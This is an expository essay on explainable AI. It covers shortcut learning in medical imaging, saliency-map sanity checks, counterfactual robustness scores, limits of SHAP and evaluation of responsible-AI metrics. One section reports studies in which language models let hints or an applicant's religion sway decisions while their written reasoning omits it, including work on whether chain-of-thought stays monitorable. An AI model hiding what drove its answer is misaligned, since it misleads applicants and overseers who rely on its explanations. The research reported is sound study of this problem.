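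Ordinary testing easily misses shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same misleading cue as the training data, so accuracy stays high. Lapuschkin's group developed SpRAy, a method for finding such cues. It produces heat maps for many pictures, showing which parts of each influenced the model's output, and sorts the maps into clusters. A cluster of maps that all highlight the same corner would reveal the tag.

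A well-documented medical case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models. Like the earlier studies, they used images with and without COVID-19 that came from different sources. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so a model could do well by recognising where an image came from.

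DeGrave and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from a Spanish region, and the models' predictive performance fell by half. Simpler models did no better. Counting an image as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it did not help either, which makes it less likely that the drop came from the two datasets defining the disease differently.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image, which suggested that the models were using these features. The researchers checked this by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

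DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations, but their study supports a weaker claim. The test on outside data was enough to show that the models should not be trusted. Without the heat maps, which suggested a cause that the swap then confirmed, a hospital would not have known how to repair the models.

Their better argument is that some shortcuts also work in new hospitals, so testing a model there can miss them. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could gain accuracy by recognising a patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise sex from X-rays in both datasets, but they used another test to show this, not an explanation.

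Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before building a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect a particular cue, such as image sharpness. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative cases better than chance, the cue is available as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method also provides evidence without explanations, but only about cues for which someone has built a detective.

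### Cues that nobody suspects

Explanations would have a clear advantage if they could expose a cue that nobody had thought of, as the readable rule about asthma did in the pneumonia project. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post-hoc methods can do this. They planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that they would know the right answer. In the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background.

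A model was confirmed to rely on the cue if adding it to images that the model had placed in other classes switched more than 85% of them to the class that went with the cue. A model counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods for the hand X-rays with a tag.

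| Heat maps compared | Similarity | A high score would mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Relying model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | the method finds a cue the model uses |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | the method raises false alarms |
| Relying model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | the method gives no warning unless the cue is in view |

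The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also, somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it, so a developer who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model was relying on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A blur has no outline for a heat map to pick out, and other real cues may be just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection model that relied on which type of scanner had taken the image.

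Adebayo and colleagues also tested *concept activation*, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but only when the user had thought to ask about them.

In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed model. The table gives the median ratings for the model that relied on a planted cue.

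| What participants saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had been warned and saw concept activation rejected the model. People who saw the influential training examples also gave the *normal* model a 3, so the examples didn't help them tell the two models apart.

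One part of this research was harsher than real life, because comparing heat maps of untagged images assumes that a developer never sees the cue. In the X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues examined, the side markers were plainly visible. Those researchers also had reason to be suspicious, because the models had just failed an outside test and the images came from different sources. The two studies are therefore compatible, since heat maps can help people identify a visible cue once they suspect there is one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposed a different way to measure detection and concluded that some post-hoc methods may reveal unknown cues.

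### Automated searches for shortcuts

These experiments tested methods that show a person one explanation at a time. More recent methods search large collections of explanations for patterns, to avoid depending on that person's suspicions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies such a procedure to four medical tasks. The procedure searches for images whose explanations or internal representations in the model are unusual. It then labels the affected images partly automatically, corrects the model and tests it again.

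*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested this kind of search on sound recordings. The researchers planted five misleading cues in training data, and the models learned to rely on four of them. By looking for concepts that recurred in the explanations, the procedure clearly identified three of the four. The fourth was wind, which it reported as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. These results are much better than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but they come from a different medium and only a handful of cues.

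Other recent work suggests that false alarms are still a problem for images. In experiments with watermarks and lightness, *Feature salience* (2026) found that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. This could be why some heat maps highlight a tag the model ignores.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes how *suppressor variables*, which appear important although they have no correlation with the outcome, can also cause confusion. Suppose a model detects a disease from the brightness of the lungs, and subtracts the brightness of the background to correct for machines that produce paler images. The background is unrelated to the disease, but the model should still use it. A heat map that highlights the background would accurately show what the model uses, but a developer could mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

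Explanations are valuable for new conditions because they suggest what to test, but the tests must establish whether a suspected weakness is real. Better data can also remove the shortcut before a model learns it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends checking images for such problems before training, and warns that adding more images does not necessarily help.

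### CERScore

Baker and Xiang also argue that explanations can *measure* robustness. Their evidence is a metric called CERScore (Counterfactual Explanation-based Robustness Score), which Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, define as the average distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual:

CERScore = average of d(x, c*).

Here x is an input, c* is the closest input to which the model gives a different answer, and d is the distance between them. To find c*, a program generates random inputs that receive a different answer, keeps the closest ones, alters and recombines them, and repeats. The program needs only the model's answers. A higher score is meant to indicate a more robust model, because the input must change more before the answer does.

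Suppose a bank approves loans based only on how much applicants owe, and people repay if they owe £5,000 or less. Four people apply, and the bank compares a model that approves applicants who owe up to £5,000 with one that approves those who owe up to £8,000.

| Applicant's debt | £3,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 | £7,000 | CERScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a different answer, £5,000 limit | £2,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £1,500 |
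| Distance to a different answer, £8,000 limit | £5,000 | £4,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 |

The model with the £8,000 limit scores twice as high, although it lends to two people who will not repay. A model that approved everyone would have no counterfactuals, so its score would have no upper limit. Sharma and colleagues also define a normalised score for comparing models trained on different data. It divides the original score by the typical distance between two members of the same class. In this example that distance is £1,000, so the normalised scores are 1.5 and 3, and the ranking stays the same.

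Sharma and colleagues write that a counterfactual "is therefore an adversarial example". If so, CERScore is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the word "explanation" in its name adds nothing. Freiesleben argues that the two differ because only an adversarial example must be misclassified. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For example, the model with the £5,000 limit correctly changes its answer when a debt rises just above £5,000.

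CERScore therefore measures the smallest change to an input that changes the answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong, which is broader than vulnerability to attack. The distinction matters little for photographs, where the smallest change is usually too slight for anyone to notice, so the new answer is almost always wrong. For loans, a small change in debt can be a good reason for a different decision, so CERScore may be a poor measure of robustness.

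The results for photographs are encouraging but limited. Sharma and colleagues scored three networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using a distance on which identical pictures score 1. Inception-v3 scored 1.17, MobileNet 1.08 and ResNet-50 1.06. CLEVER, an earlier measure that needs access to a model's internals, ranked them in the same order. But two unrelated measures would rank three networks the same way by chance one time in six, and the confidence intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlapped. The search may also miss the nearest counterfactual, which would make a model seem more robust than it is.

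Whether a counterfactual explains anything depends on who reads it. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactuals and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and attribute the difference between them to what the inputs mean. An applicant understands "a debt of £2,500", but nobody would learn much from a list of 784 altered pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and calculate how far apart their results can be.

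A program calculates CERScore by averaging the distances between inputs and their counterfactuals. No one has to read the counterfactuals, and the calculation would be the same if the researchers had called them attacks. CERScore shows that the same search can be used to produce explanations and to measure robustness, but it doesn't show that measuring robustness depends on explaining the model.

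### The duality between explanations and adversarial examples

A stricter kind of explanation is provably connected to adversarial examples. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. A *counterexample* is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a different prediction.

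Their example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. Two explanations guarantee the prediction "will wait":

- the restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not expensive, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one fact. Otherwise, some input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions. Anyone who has all the explanations can therefore work out all the counterexamples by finding the minimal sets of facts that contradict every explanation.

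In the restaurant example, a wait of more than 60 minutes contradicts both explanations, so it is a counterexample by itself. The other two counterexamples both include "not some customers", which contradicts the first explanation, and add either "not the weekend" or "expensive", each of which contradicts the second. The same procedure turns a complete list of counterexamples back into the explanations.

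Taking the counterexample closest to a particular customer's situation and leaving all the other facts unchanged gives an adversarial example for that customer. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a similar link for attacks measured by the number of features they change. If changing a set of three features can alter the answer, that set explains why the model did not give another answer and shows that an attack on three features exists.

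These papers count any change of prediction as an adversarial example, even if the new prediction is correct, so Freiesleben's distinction applies here too. The duality supports neither side, because a complete set of explanations or of weaknesses could be used to derive the other.

In practice, using robustness checks to produce explanations has been more useful than the reverse. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compute explanations with software that checks for adversarial examples. They consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the original and look for a minimal set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the same prediction for all of those inputs. The procedure starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the software checks whether any input within that distance now gets a different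 prediction. If one does, the procedure fixes that feature again.

In their example, a model outputs "yes" if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ + x₃ is at most 4x₁. All three inputs start at 1, and the changes to them can total at most 1.

1. Release x₁. It can fall to 0, which changes the answer, so fix it again.
2. Release x₂. It can rise to 2, but 4 is still more than 2 + 1, so leave it free.
3. Release x₃ as well. The two free inputs can now add up to at most 3, so leave it free.

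The explanation is x₁ alone. Without the limit on distance, it would have to include all three inputs, because a large enough x₂ or x₃ would also change the answer.

Huang and Marques-Silva tried the procedure on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 internal units of a common type. Earlier methods for computing such explanations could handle only a few tens of these units. The improvement came from the robustness software, and the procedure can in principle explain any model that such software can check. Explanations of this kind therefore depend on progress in proving robustness. If no input within the chosen distance gets a different answer, the explanation contains no features, because none has to stay fixed.

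### Robust training and readable gradients

One study that Baker and Xiang cite also suggests that robustness can help with explanation. It compared models trained only on ordinary images with models trained on adversarial examples as well. For each model, the researchers mapped the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. On two datasets, the maps for the robustly trained models more closely matched the regions that the models should have used.

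Training a model to withstand small changes plausibly stops it from relying on faint patterns scattered across an image, so its gradients concentrate on larger shapes that people recognise. Noise can have a similar effect without retraining the model. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work in which averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of an image produced much more readable maps. Baker and Xiang suggest that robust training might even make separate heat-map methods unnecessary, in which case explanations would be a benefit of robustness rather than a basis for it.

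In another of their examples, by contrast, an explanation method did improve a model. Researchers first trained a network on adversarial examples alone to identify malicious software. They then calculated SHAP values for its inputs, used them to build a second set of adversarial examples, and trained the final network on that set. It was more accurate on unseen data than a network that had received only the usual adversarial training. Because the SHAP values went straight into the training data, the procedure would have worked even if nobody had read them.

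## Whether explanations are true to the model and help people

Unlike the researchers who put SHAP values into their training data, a refused loan applicant has to read the explanation and decide what to do about it. The bank can meet a requirement to explain only if the explanation is true to the model and the applicant can use it. These conditions conflict. Mattioli and colleagues point out that a full specification of a model and its training data might be a complete explanation, but nobody could understand it, while an explanation that people can understand is only approximately correct.

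### Three measures of faithfulness

A *deletion test* removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes. For a loan application, removing an input can mean replacing it with the average applicant's figure. The refused applicant scored 37 on the bank's new model. Replacing their debt with the average raises the score by 20 points, replacing their income raises it by 18, and replacing their time in the job lowers it by 3. SHAP ranked the three inputs in the same order, so its explanation passes the test.

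Deletion is harder to interpret with photographs. Blanking out part of a picture produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change only because the picture looks odd. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without the feature, but the retrained model may switch to a correlated feature, which makes the deleted one look unimportant. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the model and so can't retrain it.

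Researchers also check explanations against a *known ground truth*, by explaining a model whose workings they already know, such as the scorecard, and comparing the explanation with the real weights. But a method that succeeds on a scorecard may still fail on a neural network, for which there is usually no ground truth.

*Stability* means that similar cases receive similar explanations. It is easy to measure, but unfaithful explanations can score well on it. A method that attributed every refusal to debt would be perfectly stable and often wrong. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. If the refused applicant's income rose from £34,900 to £35,100, just above the limit for the hidden penalty, the SHAP value for debt would correctly jump from −16 to −12.

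### Heat maps that ignore the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this principle into two tests for heat maps, also called saliency maps.

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of its training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a heat map looks the same for the original network and either altered one, it can't be showing what the original had learned.

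Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. In the first test, the maps from both failed methods hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image. After the researchers randomised several of the network's layers, the method's map of a bird still looked like a bird, but it no longer agreed with the original map about which pixels counted for or against the answer. The method multiplies its result by the difference between the image and the reference, so the shapes in the image appear in the map regardless of what the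 network has learned. An edge detector, which uses no model at all, produced pictures very similar to some of the heat maps.

Someone who judges a heat map by eye could therefore accept one that has nothing to do with the model. Other measures can miss the problem too. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods that fail these tests had done well on other measures. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. Passing these tests is only a minimum. In the later experiments with hand X-rays, heat maps differed between models but still highlighted a planted hospital tag when the model ignored it.

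### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then defined measures of disagreement based on what the data scientists cared about. *Feature agreement* is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both explanations, and *sign agreement* counts only the shared features that push the prediction in the same direction.

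The loan applicant's explanations do badly on these measures. The table ranks the inputs by the size of each number, ignoring its sign.

| | SHAP | LIME, per £1,000 or year | LIME, per £10,000 or year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −14 (2nd) | +1 (3rd) | +10 (2nd) |
| Debt | −16 (1st) | −2 (2nd) | −20 (1st) |
| Years in job | +3 (3rd) | +3 (1st) | +3 (3rd) |

When money is measured in thousands of pounds, no input has the same rank in the SHAP and LIME explanations, so their rank agreement is zero. When it is measured in tens of thousands, rank agreement is perfect, although the model and the applicant are the same. With either unit, SHAP and LIME give income opposite signs, because SHAP compares the applicant's low income with the average, while LIME estimates the effect of a higher income.

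Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 knew that they could not directly compare the numbers from different methods, but many still expected the order and signs to match. Mattioli and colleagues trace such conflicts to the methods' assumptions about what an explanation is. Integrated Gradients, for example, explains an input only relative to a reference point, so it cannot explain why the model made a prediction without that comparison.

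Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement between six explanation methods varied widely in tests on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

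Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things, but knowing that does little to help someone who has to choose between them. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 academics and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

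### Agreement as a condition

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that we should trust an explanation only if different methods with the same goal produce it. The idea comes from experimental science. If several instruments with different weaknesses give the same reading, the reading is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. For two methods that explain the same prediction, the condition is

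distance(explanation 1, explanation 2) < ε,

after converting both explanations to a comparable form. ε is the largest difference that users can tolerate in a given context.

Agreement between explanation methods can mislead when they share a flaw. Two heat-map methods that both trace the edges in a picture would agree about every picture, even if the network's weights were random. Schuster and Boge therefore also require the methods to give different explanations for clearly different models or predictions. Before a method is compared with others, they require it to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The randomisation tests check whether a method's explanations differ when the cases do.

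Two methods can meet these conditions and still share a flaw. For example, both might vary income and debt independently, and so test combinations that no real applicant has. They could give different explanations for different models, yet agree that a model relies on a rule that never affects a real decision. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to find out how often explanations that meet the conditions are right.

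The condition can also be too strict. SHAP and LIME both aim to explain a single decision, so they could be said to have the same goal. The bank would then have to reject two correct explanations of the applicant's score. The proposal works only if "the same goal" means answering exactly the same question.

### What a SHAP value cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using SHAP values to infer how changing a feature would affect a model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, a negative SHAP value for debt does not reliably show that paying off some debt would help, though it is natural to read it that way.

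Suppose a bank uses a model that scores applicants on their debt alone, and compares an applicant who owes £10,000 with two others, who owe £2,000 and £18,000. Here are three models the bank might be using.

| Score at a debt of | £2,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 | £11,000 | £18,000 | SHAP value at £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 66 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 34 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 66 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 0 |
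| Model 3 | 66 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 34 | 0 |

The average score of the two comparison applicants is 50, and the applicant also scores 50, so the SHAP value for debt is 0 under all three models. Yet paying off £1,000 would raise the applicant's score under Model 1, leave it unchanged under Model 2 and lower it under Model 3. The SHAP value correctly measures how far the score is from the average, but not how the score would respond to a small change in debt.

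The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under four assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, or locally accurate in Lundberg and Lee's terms: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the comparison data.
- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own term.
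- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the comparison data include values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich family, which includes models that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Now imagine a user who sees only the attribution and wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as a score that rises with debt and one that falls. Whatever rule the user follows,

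specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. A rule that detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it must also raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some other model, which is no better than flipping a weighted coin.

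The result does not apply to the scorecard. If the user knows that a model is a weighted sum, the attributions reveal its weights. The theorem also concerns the least favourable models, so SHAP might still work well on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, with ten neural networks for each. They checked whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

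Changing the input and rerunning the model, as the bank does to find a counterfactual, is more reliable but takes longer with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs. The test would detect sensitivity in more than 90% of cases, without false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly.

### Whether language models name what influenced them

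A language model can explain its own decision, and many models also write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is easy to read, but a bank that used a language model to assess loans would need to know whether the text was faithful to how the model made its decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that researchers can test. They change one thing in the input, and the explanation counts as faithful if it mentions that thing when the decision changes and omits it when the decision stays the same.

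Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied this idea to seven language models from 2025, which decided on loans, job interviews and university places. One language model read a small sample of applications and suggested factors that might matter. The researchers then created pairs of applications that differed in one factor. They looked for factors that changed decisions but were mentioned in the models' reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

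In the loan task, with 2,500 synthetic applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. An applicant who received the first explanation would have tried to reduce their debt. Comparing decisions on paired applications revealed the influence of religion, which nobody could have found by reading that explanation.

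Other researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Cases where the answer changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
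|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% |

Faithfulness rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The rates also depend on the judging method. When Young instead searched for key phrases and referred only unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall rate was 82.6%. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted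 looser acknowledgements.

People who see only a model's final answer learn less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. A company that shows customers only the final answer would therefore hide most disclosures of the hint.

Newer models have the same weakness, although it seems to have a limit. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions that each model could already answer. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance, and often didn't disclose it. GPT-5.5 followed hints to a wrong answer without disclosing it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer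 without a hint. For two other models, the difference was only 3 points.

When models had to do a calculation to work out what the hint meant, the rate at which they followed it without saying so fell close to chance for most models. One explanation is that models can do a hard calculation only by writing it out, where a reader can see it. But Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the models were unable to work out the hint or just less inclined to use it. This limit also does little to help loan applicants, because a model can favour one religion over another without a calculation.

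*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. As evidence, it reports that sampling more attempts at the same question made it more likely that at least one was faithful. That is weak evidence, since a model that mentioned the hint at random in 20% of attempts would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in ten. The paper also found that this increase was steep for some kinds of hint and almost flat for others, which is harder to attribute to chance. The distinction is reasonable, because no short explanation can include everything. But an applicant receives one explanation, and if it omits the factor that decided the case, it is inadequate for them whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

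The bank could ask a language model for an explanation that is easier to check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change. They then gave the edited text back to the model to see whether its answer changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

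When the researchers asked the models to identify the main reasons for an answer before editing, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as relevant. But they also changed the answer less often, so the explanations had become more convincing and less faithful. With a loan, the bank could catch this by rerunning the application with the figures from the explanation.

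### Studying a model's internal calculations

Some researchers study the numbers that a model computes internally instead of the text it writes. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact, such as an applicant's religion, from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To find out, researchers have to alter the numbers and see whether the decision changes.

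Optimists think methods that examine a model's internals could reveal what its written reasoning omits. Young cites probing studies suggesting that models' internal representations contain information about whether an answer is correct that does not appear in their reasoning. Schuster and Boge describe *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, as an attempt to meet the demand that explanations identify causes. SHAP and LIME do not attempt this, since they only measure how the output responds to the input.

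Boge gives a reason for scepticism in separate work. A quantity in a scientific model usually stands for something, such as the mass of a planet, but a network's weights and activations are "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". A researcher who knows them all still has to find out what, if anything, they represent. There can also be millions of parameters, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

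These methods are therefore better suited to answering a specific question than to fully explaining a decision. Concept activation, for example, detected the tag in the hand X-rays only when the user thought to test for it. A bank that suspects that its model uses religion could test for that, but it would still have no complete list of reasons to send to the applicant.

### Saying that one understands

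Baker and Xiang support their claim about transparency with four studies that asked people for their opinions of explanations.

| Who took part | What the system did | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Classified chest X-rays | Counterfactuals were the easiest explanations to understand, and every kind was better than none |
| Clinicians | Assessed the cognitive health of people in residential care | The text explanations were easy to understand |
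| University students | Decided on admissions to graduate school | LIME and charts of each feature's average effect made the model easier to understand, SHAP less so |
| Members of the public | Reported a self-driving car's confidence in its decisions | Confidence with information about earlier situations was best, and confidence alone was worst |

Baker and Xiang's summary gives no sample sizes, and they acknowledge that each study used a different survey, so the results aren't directly comparable. The more serious problem is that people can be wrong about what they understand, so they might rate a clear explanation that misdescribed the model as highly as a faithful one. Even experts can be overconfident. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which data scientists did not understand common explanation methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

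A better test is what people can do with an explanation. One option is to ask them to *predict the model's decisions*. An applicant who has read that the bank would have approved the loan with a debt of £2,500 should be able to predict that it would still refuse at £5,000, where the score is 55. Some evidence suggests that explanations help people understand a model. Pi describes work by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in which interactive visual explanations improved non-experts' comprehension of an algorithm's decisions.

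People who understand a model may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct mistakes. In the dog-breed experiment, heat maps did little to make people reject a faulty model. People may focus on the explanation instead of the case, or take its presence as a sign of quality.

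Explanations can also cause *over-reliance*, in which people follow advice they should have rejected. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 80 of 100 loans, and an officer makes the final decision on each.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Advice followed in total | 72 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 74 |

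These invented figures show how explanations could increase trust in the model while making decisions slightly worse. The explanations would look successful on a questionnaire about trust. Pi reports a study by Han Liu and colleagues in which interactive explanations led people to rate the AI's help as more useful, but improved their performance only marginally and may have reinforced their biases.

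Refused applicants most need to be able to find something to contest. Pi notes that the simplified tasks in most experiments are poorly suited to studying this ability, because contesting a decision depends on a real setting with real consequences. A bank could run a more realistic trial using applications it knows contain an error, such as a paid-off loan still listed as unpaid. It would send half of these applicants a SHAP chart and the other half a letter with their figures and a counterfactual, count how many in each group reported the error, and then correct every file.

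## Whether responsible AI metrics measure what they name

A bank that counts how many applicants find a planted error is directly measuring something it wants its letters to achieve. Baker and Xiang looked for ways to measure responsible AI in 2023 and found few that were so direct. A few metrics existed for fairness and robustness, but researchers had not widely validated them. Researchers measured transparency by surveying users, but each survey used different questions. How to measure accountability, privacy and safety was still an open research topic.

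### A collection of 791 measures

More metrics existed than this suggests. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, by Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), lists 791 measures from 257 papers published between 2011 and 2023. They searched two databases of computing research for 11 ethical principles, followed up citations and consulted three experts. They screened the titles and abstracts of 1,618 papers and read 593 in full. They included only papers that described how to measure one of the principles, and excluded systems with a physical body, such as self-driving cars.

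The dataset has one row per measure and 16 columns for details such as how to apply the measure and what kind of harm it concerns. The paper's total of 12,067 "data points" appears to be the number of filled cells, not the number of measurements taken.

Fairness accounts for 45.0% of the measures, transparency for 20.5%, privacy for 14.0% and trust for 10.3%. The other seven of the 11 principles, which include responsibility, dignity and sustainability but not robustness, make up the remaining tenth.

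The dataset contains more than 160 measures of transparency, the principle for which Baker and Xiang saw a significant gap. But most of these assess how well people understand a system or how good its explanations are. They would not help a regulator find out whether a company had disclosed its test results. The large number of measures also does not show that any of them work.

### Parts, hazards and harms

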